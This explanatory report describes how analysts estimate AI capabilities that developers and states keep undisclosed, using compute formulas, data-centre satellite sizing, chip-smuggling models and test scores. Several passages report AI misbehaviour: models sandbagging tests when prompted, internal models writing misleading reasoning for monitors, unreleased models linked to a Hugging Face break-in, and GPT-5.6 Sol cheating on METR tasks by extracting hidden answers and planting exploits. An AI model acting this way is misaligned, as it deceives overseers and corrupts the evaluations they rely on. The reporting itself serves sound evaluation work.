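# How analysts rate undisclosed AI capabilities when information is missing

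## What is hidden, and what a rating has to say

Undisclosed AI capabilities are things that an AI developer or a state can do with AI but has not publicly shown or documented. Analysts in governments and research institutes estimate them from outside, using partial evidence such as chip purchases, power consumption, released models, incidents and remarks by staff. Many analysts turn the estimate into a rating, a short verdict such as "level 3 of 5" that an official can use without repeating the work. The actor (the developer or state under assessment) nearly always knows more than the analyst, and it often has commercial or security reasons not to share what it knows.

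### The Riemann proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code on his website. The code contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). His note did not name the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out the same day. A later International Business Times article, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), identified it as an internal version.

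Outsiders confirmed in about a day that the proof was correct. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. Volunteers compiled the code, used two independent tools to confirm that its theorem matches the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and ran the proof through several separately written checkers. The Lean community blog then certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) logged his own checks of all 175,187 modules in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. None of these checks required access to the model, but they cover only the proof, not how Alpöge, who chose the approach, and Claude divided the work. Outsiders have little evidence of that beyond Alpöge's account.

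How long the capability existed before outsiders knew of it depends on whether one counts from the finished proof or from the start of the work. Alpöge dated the result to late on the Sunday before, when he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it. The company's shares began trading on the Thursday, and the note appeared on the Friday, so the finished proof stayed private for about five days. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* puts the whole effort at around six weeks. If the same version of the model was used throughout, which outsiders cannot check, that would mean Anthropic was running a model able to do much of the work from early October.

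They did have a warning, because Anthropic had announced in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a certain function lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts, and the model's paper raised that lower bound to 67.2%. The company said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved" than a week before.

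Both statements may well have been correct as worded. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's proof has a different starting point, a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Anyone who took a remark about one method as a limit on what the developer could do by the end of the year would have been mistaken.

### What an actor can keep to itself

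The proof points to one thing that is hidden, a finished model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, so the size of the gap remains open. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, since the Riemann proof came from one such model while the public was trying out others. That same week, Willison (2026) reported on how users compared OpenAI's Astra 6.2 with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Mills also describes a debate inside the companies about keeping their strongest models for internal work and no longer releasing them, which could make the gap permanent.

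Outsiders may know that a model exists without knowing what its owners do with it. Anthropic did publish the details of the August result. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, prompted Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The first attempt produced 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and the model spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner contributed mostly encouragement. An analyst who had seen only the first attempt would have rated the model much lower.

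AI models depend on chips, electricity, data, staff and money, which actors disclose unevenly. Anthropic's share offering raised $81 billion, but outsiders cannot work out from this public figure how large the next training run will be.

A state's own AI programme is even harder to rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that the upper limit of a state's AI capabilities is classified, and that public sources support only limited inferences about it. The paper also cites expert opinion that determined states could steal leading models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A state that had done so would have a capability that doesn't show up in its chip purchases.

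### Capability, resources, intent and use

That last possibility shows why analysts have to state what they are rating. Capability is what an actor can do, resources are what it can use to do it, intent is what it plans or wants to do, and use is what it actually does. Analysts often have evidence about one of these when their readers want to know about another. For example, an analyst might rank a developer second in the world by its number of chips, and after the ranking has passed through several briefings, a minister might be told that the developer has the second-best model.

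The slide from capability to intent is as easy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gives a clean example of keeping them apart in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Its testers found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose in a test when prompted to, a behaviour known as sandbagging. They had no evidence of models doing so unprompted. The first finding is about what a system can do and the second about what it tends to do, and a headline that "AI can cheat on safety tests" would blur the two. (The second may also have aged: Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have produced misleading written reasoning for human monitors.)

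A capability can also be used without its developer intending it. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models, and treats it as a safety failure. For an analyst, the incident is good evidence of what those models could do but poor evidence of what their developer wanted. A developer may also choose not to use a capability it has. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". This is a statement of intent, which the company can revise without changing its models. AISI warns that its tests do not capture every factor behind a capability's real-world effect.

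### Four ways in which information goes missing

Some information is missing because nobody, including the actor, has measured it. Barnett and Thiergart observe that testers can look only for capabilities they have thought of. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described how the company's models have improved on one internal measure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects new capabilities to appear as the figure falls further, and that he concedes OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. No leak or inspection could recover this kind of information, because no record of it exists.

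Other information exists and stays in the building. Until that essay appeared, the measure itself was an example. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of text or code. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th correct token. A lower value is better. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 began producing answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

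Developers normally guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which also found no comparable figures from other laboratories. Pachocki said OpenAI had kept its numbers private because they show competitors where it stands, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures now outweighed this. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. When a figure is withheld for reasons like these, an analyst can at least suppose that it exists and ask who has seen it.

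Concealment goes further than ordinary non-publication, because the actor takes steps to keep outsiders from finding out or to mislead them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. Alpöge wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" before he could announce, but he did not explain the constraint, and he rejected a cynical reading of the timing. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment. A few days' silence around a share offering could have a routine legal explanation. The distinction still matters for the estimate, because silence on a subject carries little information when an actor merely publishes little, whereas an actor that hides selectively leaves gaps just where the missing values would be most informative.

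Published figures can mislead too, even when they are accurate. OpenAI's numbers cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them, because the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. An analyst with only this curve would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled. Comparisons across companies are more misleading still, because scores depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and on its training data. The forecaster and philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

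Test scores have the same weakness. Barnett and Thiergart cite a result published in 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on a first attempt and 100% with several. The 5% figure was correct for the original experiment but greatly underestimated what the model could do. Other figures mislead for simpler reasons. Hindustan Times and the Associated Press both repeated Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 pages for the machine-generated material behind his proof, and he later apologised for what International Business Times called a joke about it.

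### From evidence to decision

An analyst who rates an actor first gathers evidence about inputs, such as chips and electricity, or about outputs, such as test scores and incidents. She uses it to estimate a quantity, then converts the estimate into a grade. Where the evidence does not allow a grade, she decides what to enter instead. She also states how sure she is, keeping the probability of her claim separate from the quality of the sources and reasoning behind it. Someone else, perhaps a regulator or a minister, then makes a decision. A mistake at the start affects every later step, and the decision-maker may see only the grade.

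Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures a resource, and analysts use it because they can sometimes estimate it from the developer's chips and electricity. They rarely get an exact number, so they give a range. A 90% interval of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP means that the analyst sees a 90% chance that the true figure lies between those values. If the analyst is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 such intervals will contain the true figure.

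A lower bound is a value that the true figure equals or exceeds. A successful test gives a lower bound on a model's capability because it shows that the model can do the task, whereas a failure may only reflect a poor attempt. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, could give only a lower bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The August result is a lower bound in the mathematical sense. Mathematicians knew that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, then that at least 67.2% do, and the November proof puts the share at 100%. Both earlier bounds were true, but mathematicians couldn't tell from them how much higher the actual share was.

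A grade is one step on an ordered scale. Level 4 is higher than level 2, but it does not necessarily represent twice the capability, and the gap between levels 2 and 3 may be far larger than the gap between levels 3 and 4. When the evidence does not support any grade, the analyst should enter "undetermined" rather than zero, because a zero would present the analyst's lack of knowledge as a finding that the actor has no capability.

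Prior and posterior probability describe how an estimate should move when evidence arrives. The prior is the probability that the analyst gives to a claim beforehand, the posterior the probability she gives it afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in August thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a model capable of settling a famous conjecture within months. She then learns that an unreleased model has produced a strong partial result. She would expect such news in 60% of cases if the developer has the capability, and in 10% of cases if it does not. Bayes' rule gives

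0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.40

so her probability rises from 10% to 40%. A colleague who started at 1% and agrees with her about everything else ends at just under 6%. Their ratings of the developer could differ by several grades although they have read the same announcement and drawn the same lesson from it.

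## Estimating from chips, computing power and electricity

Analysts who disagree about what a developer's models can do may still agree about its chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, along with buildings, power and cooling for them. Outsiders can track much of this through sales figures, building permits, customs records and satellite images. Analysts can use these sources to estimate a developer's resources, but they need further assumptions to estimate its models' capabilities.

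### Two formulas for training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that keeps databases on AI development, gives two direct ways to calculate a model's training compute when the developer has not published it. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the chips reach. Chips spend part of every run waiting for data from memory or other chips, so large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of peak speed.

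Take ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI's blog post put the training of the largest version at roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With a utilisation of 30%, this gives

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

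OpenAI reported only the 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed that the training used 16-bit arithmetic, because a large company probably would have in 2020, and it also assumed a utilization rate of 30%. At 50% utilization, the estimate of training compute would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

The other method counts the arithmetic itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. For a language model, each token counts as one example. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.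 The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network (a "mixture of experts"), and for those the analyst should count only the active parameters.

The formula is a shortcut that can be checked against a full count. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI added up the model's operations layer by layer and got about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for 7.5 billion tokens of training. Putting the model's 213 million parameters into the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% too high. The result is too high because the formula includes some 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which the model reads without doing arithmetic on them. An error of this size rarely matters for a rating, because the inputs may be off by a factor of ten.

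Epoch AI prefers the second formula when it has the facts, because that formula does not require a guess about utilisation. But it requires the parameter count and the amount of training data, and developers of leading models rarely publish either. The hardware formula requires the chip-time, the type of chip and the number format, and analysts fill gaps in these from context. If Google did not name the chip it used to train a model, they assume it was the generation of Google's own chips that was current that year. If the length of the run is missing, they look at similar runs.

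A wrong guess about utilisation, if it falls within the usual range, changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. The number format can matter more. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one V100 but did not report the arithmetic precision, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of both the hardware and the duration, and it labels such estimates "speculative", which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. Without even second-hand reports, analysts can infer compute from a model's test scores, but only if somebody has tested the model.

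Analysts usually have none of this information for an unreleased model, and they may not know that the training run took place. They can still estimate how large a run the developer could have carried out, but they need to know what chips it has.

### Sizing a data centre from outside

AI data centres are large and hot. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the operator has to remove it, usually with equipment that stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use this. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of several hundred commercial products to work out how much heat such equipment can remove. Two formulas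 lead from there to the chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Overheads cover everything besides the chips that draws power or gives off heat, such as lighting, memory and network switches. An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,450 watts with its share of the overheads, so a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power could run about 69,000 of them.

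At Google's data centre in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure. Because diesel generators pollute, operators also need an air-quality permit for them, and the application often lists how many there are and how much power each supplies. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had figures from six separate sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

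Epoch AI expects four out of five of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is very good for this kind of work, but it may be optimistic, because the team tuned the cooling model on the same reference sites that it used to measure the error. The model can still fail on new kinds of equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They caught the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size, but they might have missed an estimate that was only twice the true value. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to read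 the images, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, better shows what analysts can do when an actor discloses little. To work out when each building began operating, analysts used the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and, in one case, the cars parked in front, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Between May and August 2026, another building began operating and the estimate rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Satellite images can't show how many racks hold equipment, so the second figure assumes that about 76% do, a rate reported for the wider Horinger area. If all the racks at this site were full, it would have about 107,000 H100e.

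The type of chip makes an even bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in the world by power, at 1,037 MW. But it has only 818,000 H100e, or about 790 per megawatt, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000 on 946 MW, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who knew only the electricity supply and assumed the wrong chip could be wrong by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI usually infers the chip from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter, which is reasonable for Google or Microsoft but much less reliable for a buyer whose purchases are secret.

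Some sites also remain undiscovered. The public database of data centres covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that these sites accounted for 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. An older dataset, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025.

Some clusters are more likely to be missing from the data than others. Small sites are easier to overlook than large ones, and American counties put their permits online more often than most other authorities do. *GPU Clusters* also anonymises its Chinese systems and rounds their specifications. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's figures to compare countries, but told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned sites. A country's total of known clusters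 therefore depends partly on how much it lets outsiders see.

### Chips smuggled to China

In late November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that a server rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was its product. The United States bans exports of these chips to China. Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia, to whom it had legally shipped the rack about a year before, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is about as strong as evidence of smuggling gets, but it accounts for only roughly 180 H100 equivalents (H100e). An analyst needs a model of the smuggling trade to estimate whether China has a hundred such racks or ten thousand.

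Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt at such an estimate. It covers chips that physically reached China by the end of 2025 and begins with a list of cases from indictments and press investigations.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
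| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| Six individual traders | about 14,900 | about 14,800 |
| Total (rows rounded) | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total, and neither is settled. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. They expressly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages in the indictment imply that more than half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The figure for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Some or all of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may be elsewhere.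 Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing.

#### The diversion route

Epoch AI goes from these cases to a total in two ways. The first follows chips as they leave legitimate supply chains. In outline:

total smuggled = alleged quantity × share that really reached China / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of the smuggling that journalists and investigators have found. Epoch AI's median estimates are about 25% for this rate and 80% for the accuracy of reports. It also discounts the two big cases separately, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the 282,000 alleged H100e to about 190,000. Multiplying by the 80% accuracy rate gives about 150,000, and dividing that by the 25% detection rate gives a total of 600,000. The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws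 random values for every uncertain quantity many thousands of times. Its median is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that interval comes from one number. Suppose that the 150,000 is exactly right:

150,000 / 0.10 = 1,500,000

150,000 / 0.80 ≈ 190,000

An analyst who thinks investigators find a tenth of the trade will estimate a total eight times as large as one who thinks they find four-fifths. The range between these two estimates is nearly the same as the published interval, although this calculation ignores every other source of uncertainty.

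The published account gives two different 90% intervals for the rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. Using 60% as the upper bound instead of 80% would raise the low total from 190,000 to 250,000 and leave the high total unchanged.

Epoch AI also based its detection rate largely on crimes other than chip smuggling, citing rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better analogies than drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can find earlier deals in the records. That is plausible for a company like Supermicro, which keeps books, but less so for someone who brings in sixty chips at a time.

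How much investigators find also depends on where they look. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, used government records and trade data to trace $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through third countries between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment, and C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

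#### The resale route

The second way starts inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal and sellers have to make themselves known to find customers. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found a similar number. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, then adds something for chips that bypass the market:

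total smuggled = sellers × chips per seller / share that passes through sellers

For 2024, the model uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. If 82% of the trade passes through such sellers, the total for the year is around 145,000. The ranges for 2025 are wider because fewer reporters counted sellers that year and one dealer reportedly sold close to $400 million worth in a few months. Over both years, the resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

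The weak point of this estimate is the volume per seller. The highest figure is almost sixty times the lowest, and the range comes from a handful of interviews with people who may have wanted to exaggerate their size.

#### The combined estimate

Epoch AI averages the two routes, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give specific quantities. This produces a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearer the resale figure despite the weights, because averaging two lopsided distributions pulls it upwards. Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either route's own. That narrowing is less justified if both routes could be wrong in the same direction, which is probably the case, since they share five of the listed cases and rely heavily on the press.

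If 660,000 chips were smuggled, they would make up about a third of China's compute. If the true number is near the bottom of the range, smuggling is a minor source and investigators already know about most of it. If it is at the top, China got more compute from smuggling than from legal imports and domestic production combined. An official deciding how much to spend on enforcement would want to know which of these is true, but cannot learn this from the estimate.

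### Three estimates that lean on each other

Two earlier estimates seem to support this one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates smuggling by shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and by front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. Separately, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the paper calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

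The newsletter ChinaTalk took the 2024 figure from CNAS and added its own simulation for 2025. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100e for the two years. The table below uses the medians from Epoch's comparison, which puts the CNAS estimate at slightly under 140,000 chips.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
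| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval, both years | | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest chips. ChinaTalk's total for both years is higher than the sum of the two annual figures above it because ChinaTalk counts each chip in the CNAS estimate as a full H100.

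The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate. The resale half of Epoch's model takes the number of sellers in 2024 and the volume per seller from CNAS, and Epoch acknowledges feedback from the people who made both earlier estimates. All three rely on largely the same newspaper investigations. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three estimates include that error.

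A better test is to make a second estimate by a different method. ChinaTalk did this for China's total compute, including domestic chips and rented capacity. One author added up the supply, and a colleague separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. They compared results only after both had finished, and both estimates were about 2.8 million H100e. The supply estimate had a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so some of the match must be luck. The match is also weak evidence about smuggling in particular, because an overestimate of smuggled chips could offset an underestimate elsewhere.

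Customs data can also point to smuggled servers. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain this gap, since smugglers have to deceive the Malaysian authorities but have much less to fear from the Chinese. In October 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components, as Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports.

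There are innocent explanations for part of the gap. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, though that could not account for a sixfold difference. If a server is made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, China might record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled AI hardware, at the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases it would correspond to roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 30% of Epoch's median, through Malaysia alone. The check makes very low totals harder to believe, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 400,000 and 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of the trade goes through Malaysia.

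The case table is now outdated. In November 2026 The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, more than all twelve of Epoch's cases combined. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify this. Reuters did obtain records of Megaspeed contracts worth $13.3 billion, some of them with a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* notes that those records do not show that the hardware reached China. The customers may have been renting it where it was already installed.

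It is not obvious how much an analyst should raise her estimate after news like this. If she keeps the detection rate at 25%, each newly discovered chip adds four to her total, so 240,000 chips would add almost a million. But a discovery this large also suggests that investigators have now found a larger share of the trade, so she should raise the detection rate too. At the other extreme, her estimate of undetected chips already included these, and the total should not change. The right answer is somewhere in between, and modellers have to decide where. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised the minimum in its simulation, and its median for 2025 increased from 240,000 to 312,000.

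### From compute to capability

Even an exact count of an actor's chips would leave its capabilities uncertain, because H100-equivalents (H100e) measure only peak speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules. By peak speed, they amount to 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, bandwidth is especially important for running models on long texts, and ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may serve users better than an H100 does. The same purchase could therefore be worth 224,000 H100s for training a model and 1.5 million for running one, an almost sevenfold difference that doesn't depend on how many chips were smuggled. According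 to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Huawei's chips also compete better with Nvidia's at answering users than at training.

Training compute also depends on how owners use their chips. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for a single 90-day training run at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula would give about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the company may use most of the site to serve customers or run hundreds of small experiments. The buildings would look much the same from above in each case.

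Outsiders often don't know who is using a rented site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster may be in one country and used by another. For China, renting abroad could matter more than smuggling, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100 equivalents of compute abroad. Smuggled chips are in China, but many arrived in lots of a few hundred, Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how many ever became part of a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

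Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, is even harder to observe. A developer that finds a way to reach the same result with half the compute has in effect doubled its stock of chips, but the gain won't appear in permits or customs records. Such methods are among developers' most closely guarded secrets. Efficiency also varies enough between developers that Epoch AI has compared only models of similar efficiency when inferring compute from test scores.

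More compute does not always mean a better model, even within one company. A developer can improve the later stages of training without pretraining a larger model, and thezvi credits those stages with most of OpenAI's progress since GPT-4. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-5, released in August 2025, below that of GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so an analyst who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

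## Estimating from the models that can be tested

Test scores would have ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 correctly. When outsiders can run a model, they can measure its capabilities without the assumptions needed to estimate them from its chips. But nobody outside the developer can run an unreleased model, so analysts have to estimate its capabilities from tests of the models they can run.

### Why a score is a lower bound

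A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt or better tools may raise it. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% is an extreme case, but careful official testers see the effect too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, gave advanced high-school maths problems to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model got between 95% and 99% right with a prompt that Z.ai supplies and scored 5–10% lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

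The result also depends on how much work the tester lets the model do and which version she can run. CAISI capped how much text each model could read and write per task, and some models might have solved more tasks with a higher cap. It tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would otherwise have lowered their scores. An analyst who has only the public version can't do this, so she may underestimate the model's capabilities.

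Even a perfect test of a released model misses anything better that the developer keeps to itself. In short:

measured score ≤ what the released model can do ≤ what the developer's best model can do

The measurement does not show how large either gap is. The first inequality assumes that the successes are genuine, but a model can score above its real ability if the answers were in its training data or if it cheated.

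### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of the test

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length means the time a human expert would need, and the model may take far less. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

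For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few sufficiently hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks in its suite, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements in that range "unstable". With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

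The model's horizon is given as "at least 16 hours", although its interval begins at 8.5, because METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours. The interval expresses the statistical uncertainty of the fitted curve, so an analyst who wants a cautious lower bound should use 8.5 hours rather than the more memorable 16. METR said that the suite could still tell a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones at this level.

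METR's later tests ran into other problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts, so it was not a simple lower bound. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks chosen to show how the model might affect AI research.

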